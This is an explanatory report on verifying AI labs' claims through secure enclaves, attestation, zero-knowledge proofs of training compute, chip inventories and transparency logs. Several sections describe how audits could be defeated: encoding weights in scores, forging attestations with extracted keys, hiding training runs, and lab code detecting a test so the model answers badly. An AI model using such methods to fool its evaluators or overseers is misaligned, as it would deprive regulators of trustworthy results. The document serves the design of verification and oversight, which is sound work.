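The auditor's program runs next to the decrypted weights, and its output leaves the enclave. A dishonest auditor could write a program that ignores the questions and encodes part of the weights in the score.

The size of the output limits how much it could steal. A score from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. The 4-bit Llama model in the prototype contains about 32 billion bits, so stealing it this way would take more than 4 billion audits. The enclave should still round the score, because a number with many decimal places can carry several times as much.

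Auditors often want to read the answers too, and these can carry far more data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can encode about 16.6 bits, so 200 answers of 1,000 tokens could hold about 400 KB. A thief would still need nearly 10,000 audits to copy the small Llama model, and millions for a model that fills terabytes. But a single audit would be enough to steal a hidden system prompt or a description of the architecture. The lab could limit the number of audits and ask a third party to check that the output looks like genuine answers before releasing it.

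Serving customers creates a similar leak, since someone who sends enough prompts can learn a lot about a model from its replies. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave does nothing to prevent this.

### Who reads the secret code

In Attestable Audits, the lab never sees the test program. To protect its weights, it relies on the sandbox, the single-number output, and the regulator having read the program. In OpenMined's first pilot, both sides read the program before approving it. That gives the lab more protection but also shows it how the test works, even if the questions stay hidden. The researcher who wrote the test could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a secret architecture.

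The lab may have secret code, such as the program that runs its model. That program could detect the test and make the model answer badly, just as Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory. The hash in the signed report wouldn't reveal this. Imamura's auditing enclave could scan the program without publishing it. However, a scanner like Bandit looks for known security mistakes, so it might miss a few lines written to lower a score.

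WhatsApp uses enclaves with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs so that its AI features can summarise messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in this system, including eight that attackers could have used to get around the privacy protections. If a company with Meta's resources makes such mistakes, an enclave that only its developers have examined deserves little trust.

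The security firm CENSUS tested attestation on cloud machines and found that the basic guarantees worked as intended. But its *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* notes that the attestation reports include measurements of firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine) whose source code wasn't available. A verifier can confirm that this firmware hasn't changed, but can't read the source code to check whether it is safe.

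A regulator could appoint a reviewer to read the test program, the lab's program and the firmware under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the hashes of the approved versions. Anyone could then check that the enclave had loaded approved code, but they would have to trust the reviewer about what that code does.

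## Forged attestations, and who should hold the machine

Even if a reviewer has approved every line of code in an enclave, the regulator's only evidence that this code ran is a report signed by the chip. Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can forge a report with any score.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted cryptographic keys from current Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. The attack, which they named TEE.fail after trusted execution environments, required physical access to the machines and equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that some of the signing keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status". A verifier that required the latest security updates would therefore still have accepted forged reports.

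The result extends to Nvidia's GPUs. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, Nvidia's attestation relies on an enclave in the machine's main processor. Someone who has the processor's key can run an AI model unprotected and still produce reports that it is protected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls Nvidia's H100 enclave the most relevant one for AI governance today because it is on the AI chip itself. Being on the chip is less of an advantage if the enclave's attestation depends on another company's processor.

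Intel and AMD did not dispute the finding. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Four months earlier, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had pointed out that both companies excluded sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, so users had to trust the place where the machine was kept.

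The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point, because the industry promotes enclaves as protection against malicious insiders, and some insiders at a data centre have physical access to the machines.

A software update is unlikely to solve the problem. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that a real fix requires changes to the processor hardware and that waiting for one is unrealistic for now. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reported another low-cost physical attack, which affected Intel and AMD machines and could forge Intel's attestation reports.

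### Why a regulator has more to fear than a cloud customer

A hospital that rents a protected machine from a cloud company worries that the company's staff might read its patients' records. The company has little to gain from that and would lose customers if anyone found out. Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and the hospital can reasonably accept this because the only people with physical access to the machine have good reason not to attack it.

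When a lab runs a test in its own data centre, the people with physical access to the machine work for the company that would benefit from a false report. They can practise extracting keys on spare machines for months, and they need only one key to forge attestations. The lab could then report that its model answered 12 of the 200 virology questions correctly when the real figure was 42. It could also set up a fake enclave, wait for the auditor to send the questions to it, and read them.

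Whether a lab would risk this depends partly on the penalty. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a rule from cryptography for cheats who want to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a lab would gain $50 million by forging an attestation to release a model three months early, and the forgery has a 10% chance of being detected. To deter the lab, getting caught would have to cost it more than $500 million. California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation is far too low, though lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of global turnover would be enough for a company with a turnover above about $17 billion.

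Renting the machine from a cloud company doesn't by itself remove the risk. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. A verifier normally accepts a report from any genuine chip with the right software, so the lab could buy a server, extract its key, and pass off that server's reports as coming from the cloud.

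Encrypted connections to enclaves have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways to tie an attestation report to a connection. None of the seven stopped an attacker from diverting the data to a different machine. The flaw affected products including the system Meta built for WhatsApp.

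### A neutral host

Imamura recommends that audits run on a machine belonging to a third party with no reason to attack either side. A lab that hosts its own audit could forge the result, and a dishonest outside host could steal the lab's secrets. Imamura considers cloud companies natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely and often keep the locations secret.

The regulator then has to trust the host's staff and trust that the host cares about its reputation. Rezabek and colleagues openly assume that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is convincing for a hospital's records but less so for AI, where the host may have a stake in the lab. Google owned the cloud in the double-blind test of its own Gemini model, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in labs whose models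 they host. A university computing centre or a cloud company with no stake in the lab would be a better choice, if it had suitable GPUs.

The lab also takes a risk by letting its weights leave its premises. A foreign intelligence service that bribed a technician at the host could steal them through a physical attack. A neutral host is therefore easier to arrange for a test that lasts a day than for a service that answers customers all year.

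### A second signature for the machine

The regulator also needs to know that the report came from the neutral host's machine and not from a server in the lab's basement. TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, adds a certificate from the host:

1. Every processor has a unique number, the chip ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the chipmaker's certificate for its key.
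2. The host reads the chip ID of each machine in its building and signs a certificate stating that the chip belongs to it.
3. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip ID in the host's certificate is the same.

A key taken from a server in a basement fails when the verifier also requires a certificate from the host, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that server's chip ID and the host never signed a certificate for that chip. Checking the host's certificate added about five milliseconds on Intel machines. If the host sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

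Sakurai assumes that attackers have no physical access to the host's machines, either in the building or during delivery. If the lab is the host, its certificate proves only that the machine belongs to the lab, which was the regulator's original concern.

Several other schemes also identify who runs a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel engineers' draft format for ownership certificates. The format leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust the named owner. Rezabek and colleagues instead link the attestation report to a separate security module that the cloud company vouches for. The table draws partly on Sakurai's comparison.

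| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key (VLEK) | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD | Other kinds of organisation probably can't use it |
| Intel's ownership endorsement (POE) | The owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager | Intel | Lasts five years by default, so it can go out of date |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud company, through a separate security module | Intel, in the prototype | Takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds, and the module could have flaws of its own |
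| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Not tied to one chipmaker | Costly checks, such as members visiting the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm | Rests on one organisation's word |

The Alliance's visits are slow, but they suit a regulator better than a certificate that one company can issue alone.

### Seals and inspectors

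If a lab won't let its weights leave the building, or its model needs more machines than any neutral host can offer, someone has to make sure that the lab doesn't tamper with its own hardware. One safeguard is a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that shows damage if anyone opens it. Chipmakers are also adding protection inside the chip. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is doing so in its Versal Gen 2 line, but these are specialised programmable chips, not the server processors in the TEE.fail tests.

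How well a seal works depends on the people who fit and inspect it. A lab could buy the same enclosure and practise opening it without leaving a trace. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make unguarded hardware fully tamper-evident against a highly capable opponent, and uses seals only as an additional layer of protection.

Cankaya's own design, meant for rival states, also relies on people. The inspecting side continuously monitors who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and it occasionally examines randomly chosen equipment. Because inspectors could be spies, the inspected side can require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%.

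Inspection also has to start before the lab has a chance to copy the machine's key. If the lab owned the machine for a month before inspectors sealed it, the lab may already have the key and could forge the machine's reports despite the seal. For a short test, the regulator could avoid this by buying a server itself, bringing it to the lab, and guarding it until the test is over.

### Revoking stolen keys

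When researchers find a flaw in an enclave's software, the chipmaker issues an update, and machines without it stop passing the check. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes this as a recovery process that requires every affected party to take part. Updating does little against physical theft of keys, since TEE.fail worked on fully updated machines.

A chipmaker can also revoke the key of an individual chip, but only after someone reports the theft. A hospital would report a stolen key as soon as it knew, but a lab that had copied the key from its own machine would keep quiet. The regulator would then have to learn about the copying from a whistleblower or an inspector.

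Imamura notes that once a chipmaker revokes a compromised version of its system, earlier certificates issued under that version also fail the check, and the auditor has to run the tests again. This is inconvenient but sensible, because a thief can backdate a forged report. A public register that recorded each report on the day it arrived would preserve some of the older results, but only if the regulator knew when the theft happened.

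### Checking the score another way

A regulator that doubts the hardware can check some of the answers without relying on it. Suppose the lab forges the report of 12 correct answers when its model really got 42. If the report has to include a commitment to all 200 answers, at least 30 of them must be false. The regulator picks 20 at random and asks for a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced each one. There is about a 97% chance that the sample includes a false answer, for which the lab couldn't produce a valid proof. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take about four minutes on one GPU. This assumes that the questions and answers are short and that the enclave ran the integer model the proofs cover.

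The regulator could instead rerun those 20 questions on another machine. This takes far less computing than a proof, but the weights have to be on that machine too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), on international agreements, suggests rerunning a fraction of a data centre's work on hardware that both sides trust. Results can differ without any cheating, because of rounding or a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that the agreement will collapse if the parties treat every mismatch as cheating, but that cheats can claim a malfunction if every mismatch is excused as one. The parties need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

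Proofs and reruns can expose a false score, but if the lab read the test questions through a fake enclave, the auditor still needs new questions.

### The chipmaker

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) observes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Much of that trust ends up with the chipmaker, which can forge a report without going near a machine. It could create a signing key on an ordinary laptop and certify that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Reports signed with that key would pass every standard check. The host's certificate in TEE Anchor wouldn't prevent this, because the chipmaker could give the false key the same chip ID as a machine that the host had endorsed. The design by Rezabek and colleagues protects better against this forgery, because a forger would also need a signature from the cloud company's security module.

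An American regulator checking an American lab can probably accept the risk of a forged attestation, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia would endanger their whole business by forging a report for one customer. But all three are American companies, and under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that the US government could not secretly order these companies to sign a false report. Americans would have the same doubts about attestation from a Chinese chipmaker. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

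This distrust already affects the chip trade. In 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* predicts that suspicion of American oversight will create openings for chipmakers in countries that buyers see as more neutral, such as France, the Netherlands and Israel. Two rivals might accept a neutral country's chips more readily than each other's, but they would still have to trust its government and everyone who handled the chips.

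Cankaya tries to do without chips that both sides trust. Each side brings a domestically made computer, both machines perform the same check on the same evidence, and the two sides compare the results. One uncompromised machine is enough to expose a false answer, but the other could still leak the lab's secrets. Both computers therefore stay inside the lab's facility, cut off from outside networks, and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

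This is still a working draft, and it covers only data centres that inspectors know about. A reader of the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objects that a government could secretly build others. Cankaya agrees but leaves the problem out of scope, considering it more political than technical.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the new US-China discussions on AI safety one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but warns that they are vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, treats human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure as complementary, and discusses how to develop verification tools that both countries can trust. If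 engineers from both countries designed and attacked the equipment together, neither side would have to rely on the other's account of how it works.

### Where enclaves still help

Many attackers, such as a hacker who has broken into a lab's network or a dishonest administrator who works remotely, have no physical access to the machine and must attack through software. Enclaves are designed to resist such attacks, but the protection is imperfect. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that could forge attestation reports on AMD systems. AMD can't dismiss this one as out of scope, because its enclaves are mainly meant to protect against a malicious host's software.

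Enclaves also make cheating harder to organise. When a lab reports its own scores, one person can falsify a score in seconds by changing a number in a document. Forging an attestation report requires people with the right skills, access to a machine, and silence afterwards from everyone involved. Any of those people could go to the authorities, and California protects employees who do.

A regulator testing one model in one country could already combine a neutral host, a certificate for the machine and 20 randomly chosen proofs. The lab would need the host's help to forge the report, and even then would have only a 3% chance of passing the spot check. Between the United States and China, enclaves are better suited to protecting the weights from hackers, while each side relies on its own computers to check the results.

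## Proving training compute: a 2026 proposal

Training compute is harder for a regulator to check than a test score. The lab can repeat a test on the same model, but training compute was used over months on thousands of chips, and the finished weights contain no record of it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way for a lab to prove how it trained a model while keeping the weights, data and architecture secret.

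Such a proof has to establish a few numbers. The rule of six operations per weight per token comes from the way training works. For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as many operations. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

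6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold. If a regulator could confirm the number of weights and tokens, and that no other training went into the model, they would know the compute.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Proof-of-learning, an older method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no zero-knowledge proofs. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit included such reruns in a plan for monitoring large training runs. Under this plan, the chips would also log values that the lab's records had to match.

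The verifier repeats only a small part of the training run, so the method takes little compute, but the machine that does the rerun needs the weights, the data and the code. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that both sides guard.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the lab did the training. The lab could write a program that skips the normal calculation and copies prepared weights out of a file labelled as data. The verifier's rerun would copy the same weights and match perfectly. The lab could also join the records of two unrelated runs. Only the interval at the join would be false, and a few random checks would probably miss it.

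In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed defences that require the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random. The verifier also checks that the weights never jump abruptly and that each checkpoint has memorized the data it was just trained on. Baker and colleagues point out that these defences rely on rules of thumb and have been tested only in limited experiments, and that someone may find new attacks.

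### The cost of proving everything

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the guarded cluster, but until recently it required far too much computation. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for models with tens of millions of weights. Other early systems proved only randomly chosen parts of a training run, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). A later system, VeriLoRA, handled a model with 13 billion weights, but it proved only the training of a small add-on, and one update took about 250 seconds on one GPU.

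Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credit Baker and colleagues with an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The design Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would add about 2 to 10%. The two figures are for different guarantees, because the proposed design avoids most of the work by checking only a small random part of the calculation.

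Some recent "proofs of training" need less computation because they prove something else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that committed weights reach a claimed value on a set of evaluation texts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so the proof can't show a regulator how many steps there were.

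### How the design works

Training proceeds in steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of text and the lab's software adjusts the weights slightly. A large run might have 100,000 steps. The lab and the auditor would go through seven stages:

1. Commit: the lab publishes one hash that covers the starting weights, the dataset and a specification. The specification describes a single training step in full, down to the order in which the chips add numbers, and stays secret.
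2. Test the set-up: the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The lab runs a real training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. Record: at every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The lab publishes these hashes in a chain, in which each link also covers the one before, so it can't alter the history later.
4. Witness: a separate device hashes the traffic on the cables between the servers.
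5. Choose: before training starts, the auditor commits to a random number. Once the lab has finished its chain and the auditor has signed the last link, the auditor reveals the number, which determines the steps and values to check.
6. Prove: the lab reloads the weights for each chosen step and runs it again. It then makes a zero-knowledge proof that the chosen values follow from the specification and match the published hashes. Where the values crossed a cable, they must also match the recorded traffic.
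7. Count: each proof includes a running total of operations and shows that the total is below the declared limit.

The specification can contain only standard training operations, so copying prepared weights from a data file would fail if the auditor checked that step.

Stage 4 includes the device because all the other evidence comes from the lab. Without it, the lab could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place while its machines did something else. Ideally, the auditor owns the device and attaches it to the cables. A quicker option is a programmable network card that signs reports of the traffic it carries, but this is a form of attestation, so the regulator would again have to worry about stolen keys and dishonest manufacturers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the card for early adopters and want auditor-owned devices everywhere eventually.

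FlashProve avoids rounding by proving an integer version of the model. Here the regulator wants to know what the chips actually calculated, so the 2026 design instead turns the chips' own rounding rules into equations, about 90 for each multiplication and addition. But Freivalds's test fails on rounded numbers, because A(Br) and Cr round at different points and can differ even when C is correct.

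The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries of C, and the lab proves each of them. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, sampling cuts the proof of one step from about 5.5 × 10^18 equations to 2.6 × 10^13.

### How many steps to check

The auditor also samples the steps. If 1% of them are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

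1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving 300 steps would cost $4.2 million, or about 4% of a $100 million training budget.

The proposal includes a cheaper mix of checks that would cost $326,000. Only 10 of the checks cover a full training step, and there is a 10% chance that those 10 steps would include a false one. The other 10,600 checks each cover one operation or a few layers. They would quickly expose a lab whose false steps were wrong throughout, but not a lab that had changed only one operation in each false step.

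An auditor who only wants to confirm the compute can use fewer checks. Suppose a lab declares that it trained a model with 405 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens, which would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. But it actually used 15.6 trillion tokens, so about 74% of its steps used text from outside the committed dataset. Checking the text used in four random steps would have a 99.6% chance of finding some of that outside text.

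The lab could also understate compute within the recorded run by training a larger model than it declared or by training for more steps. If the model is wider, its hash tree of weights has the wrong shape, and if it has extra layers, they show up as mismatched values and additional traffic. If the lab trains for more steps, the device on the cables counts more rounds of traffic than the chain has links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit against these tricks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

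A lab could train a model in secret, then swap its weights into the declared run halfway through and carry on. In a modest run of 100,000 steps, only one step would be false, and 300 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is weak against a single well-chosen false step. A simple test on every step, such as Choi and colleagues' check for abrupt jumps, would suit this case better. Proving every step in full would also work but is a distant goal.

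A lab could cheat even more easily by committing to the secret model as its starting weights. Every later step would then be genuine, but the proof would count only the compute used after that point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues defer proving where the starting weights came from to a later version. The obvious remedy is to generate the starting weights from a public random number. A lab that is continuing an earlier model should have to link the new run to the earlier run's proof and add the two totals.

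### Measured and estimated figures

Nobody has built the whole system. The table separates what the researchers measured from what they calculated or expect.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on Llama 7B with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate values | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate that assumes improved software |
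| Total added cost of training | About 2 to 10% | The two figures above, applied to a model with 405 billion weights |
| Storage for the weights of 100 steps | 81 TB | Calculated |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Mixed set of checks for a whole run | $326,000 | Calculated from the same assumption |
| Time until a deployable prototype | About 36 months | Forecast from June 2026 |

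Training has to be exactly repeatable because a rerun that differs in one rounding would produce different hashes. The measured slowdown from making it repeatable grew with the length of the texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, about 2,000 times as many as in the test. Large runs also split single matrix multiplications between GPUs. Separate tests of the communication this requires found that the repeatable settings cut bandwidth by 64 to 89%. That could add another 6 to 10% to the time per step until someone writes special software, though it may matter less if the GPUs can calculate while they wait for data.

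At two bytes per weight, one copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so 100 copies take 81 TB. Copies from all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB. To avoid storing that much, the auditor could choose and check steps in short windows, before the lab deletes the data. The lab could also keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. In either case, if the lab can't reproduce a chosen step, the auditor should count it as a failure and not draw another.

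Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems:

| Area | Problems | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 3 | Find cheaper checks for rounded arithmetic, reduce the equations per operation, and prove how training adjusts the weights |
| Repeatable training | 2 | Reduce the slowdown in attention layers to under 5%, and support other makers' chips |
| Independent witnesses | 4 | Build a device that hashes 400 gigabits a second, match traffic to the model's values, observe traffic inside servers, and tell hardware errors from cheating |
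| Other kinds of training | 3 | Cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and several data centres |
| Tools | 1 | Convert ordinary training code into a specification |

The researchers consider proving how the weights are adjusted the riskiest problem. ZkAudit has proved this step for small models in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has done it for a full language model with the rounding that GPUs use. The first target is to prove this step for a model with one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that turns out to be impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the system.

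A subtler problem is that chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and a run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. As with reruns of a test, the lab and the auditor would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

The 36-month timeline therefore depends on several groups solving hard problems at the same time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare it with six to ten years for designing special verification chips and installing them in data centres. Even if the prototype takes only 36 months, it would arrive in mid-2029, two and a half years after New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

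### Why a ceiling is harder to prove than a floor

A lab can prove that it used at least 10^25 FLOP by proving that a single training run used that much. Such a proof might help the lab show that it had used its share of a publicly funded computer.

Regulators usually care about the opposite claim. If an agreement forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP, a lab has to show that it has never done one. It could prove that run A used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and run B used 5 × 10^24, while run C used 10^26 on undeclared chips. The chains for A and B would have no missing links because C was never part of them, and there is no customer to notice that C is missing.

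The regulator therefore has to start with the chips. If it knows where all the large groups of AI chips are and what each was doing, run C could not have escaped its notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating the chips and checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run as separate goals.

### Counting chips and chip-hours

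Baker and colleagues propose tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake. The inventory would have to include chips owned by cloud companies, since a lab can rent chips as well as buy them. Starting such a system with new chips is easier than tracing those already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that half a million H100s shipped in 2023 alone.

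A small gap in the inventory would be enough to hide a large training run. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training program might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 5,000 H100s, or 1% of the 2023 shipments, could do 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The same arithmetic applies to chips the regulator knows about. If a company has 100,000 H100s and can account for 95% of their working time, the missing 5% is again equivalent to 5,000 chips. Even at 99%, the remaining 1% would be enough to train a model above the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit rules with wide margins of error.

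Power meters provide only limited evidence of training compute. They show that a chip was busy, but a busy chip can do anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its peak operations, depending on the task and the software. Training programs also often calculate the same intermediate result twice to save memory, which uses electricity without adding to the compute total under the rule of six.

The regulator can instead work out how long the declared training should have taken. At 40% of peak, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 26 million H100-hours. If the meters show 40 million H100-hours, the lab has 14 million to explain. It may have used inefficient software, or it may have trained a second model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To tell these apart, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. They also suggest helping honest labs reach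 the expected efficiency, so that fewer hours go unexplained.

Network records provide a further check. A large training run makes thousands of servers exchange results at every step, and devices on the cables can record this traffic. But a link can carry 100 GB a second, enough to fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds, so the devices can keep only samples or hashes.

They also miss traffic between GPUs in the same server. This matters little for detecting a hidden run, because a single server with eight H100s would need about a century to reach 10^25 FLOP. It matters more for checking a declared run, because there is no independent record of part of the calculation.

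None of these devices can find a data centre that the regulator has never heard of. But a violator would need people to build it, supply it and train the model, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 529 contributors named in the paper on Llama 3. A secret project could manage with fewer, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering, so evidence from insiders may become weaker over time.

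### Models that the design does not cover

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and dense models use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are instead mixtures of experts, like the one in the FlashProve tests. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, so counting them all would overstate its compute about thirtyfold. To prove the correct figure, the lab would also have to commit to the router's choices at every step. The traffic between servers would be harder to interpret because it depends on those choices.

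In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem. A program then marks them, and the lab trains the model on the results. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, even if the lab later discards the solution, so the rule of six undercounts the total. To make the solutions repeatable, the lab would have to commit to the random numbers used to generate them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming, which a fixed program can mark. The lab has to prove more if the marks depend on people's preferences or another model.

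This gap is serious for anyone checking whether a lab stayed under a limit on training compute. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a lab could prove that pre-training used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then use another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total would exceed the limit, but the proof would cover only pre-training.

Some labs spread a training run over several data centres. Different companies may control the cables between them, so one auditor can't simply attach a device to every link. The auditors would need to combine records from several sites whose clocks disagree and whose owners may not trust one another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add all three cases without starting again, but they haven't worked out the details.

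### What a lab can prove about its training data

Once a lab has committed to its dataset, it can prove that the dataset contains a particular document by opening one path in the Merkle tree. The step proofs show that sampled batches came from that dataset in the declared order. Together, these proofs would let a lab confirm to a newspaper that it had trained on the articles it paid for. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* suggests that a provider could also prove the result of a calculation on its private dataset, such as the number of documents in each language.

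In the 2026 design, the lab and the auditor test claims about the dataset's content by agreeing on a public program that flags, for example, dangerous biology. The lab runs the program on randomly chosen entries and proves the results in zero knowledge. If the program flags none of 459 entries, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would flag fewer than 1% of all entries.

A 1% ceiling is far too high for a dangerous subject, because 1% of a dataset of 15.6 trillion tokens is 156 billion tokens. Ten thousand virology papers of 10,000 tokens each would total only 100 million tokens, or about one part in 156,000 of the dataset. If all the entries were the same length, the auditor would need about 720,000 random samples for a 99% chance of finding one from those papers. Sampling can't prove that the data contains no virology, so the lab would have to run the program on every entry.

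A proof can also cover how a lab handles personal data during training. In differentially private training, the lab limits how far any one record can change the weights and adds random noise, so that records are hard to recover from the finished model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that show, step by step, that a lab did both. A hospital could use such a proof to assure patients that it followed this method, without showing anyone their records.

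All these proofs depend on what the committed files appear to contain. Baker and colleagues warn that a lab could disguise biological sequences as another kind of data so that a classifier would not recognise them. They suggest comparing the dataset's statistics with those of ordinary text and code. An auditor could also ask the lab to show where randomly chosen documents came from. A page from a public collection several years old would be reassuring, because the lab would have had to plan the disguise before the collection appeared.

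## Proving that safeguards are in use

A lab trains a model once, but the model's safeguards have to work every time somebody uses it. Labs mainly rely on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on running a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads prompts and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. The model and the classifier both run on the lab's servers, where a regulator can't see them. Apple had a similar problem with its customers, who couldn't see what its servers did with their data, and its solution has been in use since 2024.

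### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone runs small AI models itself and sends harder requests to Apple's servers. Apple promises that the servers use the data only to answer the request, and that even its own staff can't read it. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone checks the server before sending anything:

1. Publish: Apple releases the software of every production build to researchers and adds its measurement to a public log.
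2. Start: a security processor in each server checks the software as it loads and signs an attestation report with the measurement.
3. Compare: the phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log.
4. Send: if the phone finds a match, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't change or delete them without detection. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree, and each new root comes with a short proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. Apple could still log a build that copies users' messages, and phones would accept it. But the entry would stay public, and researchers could examine the build.

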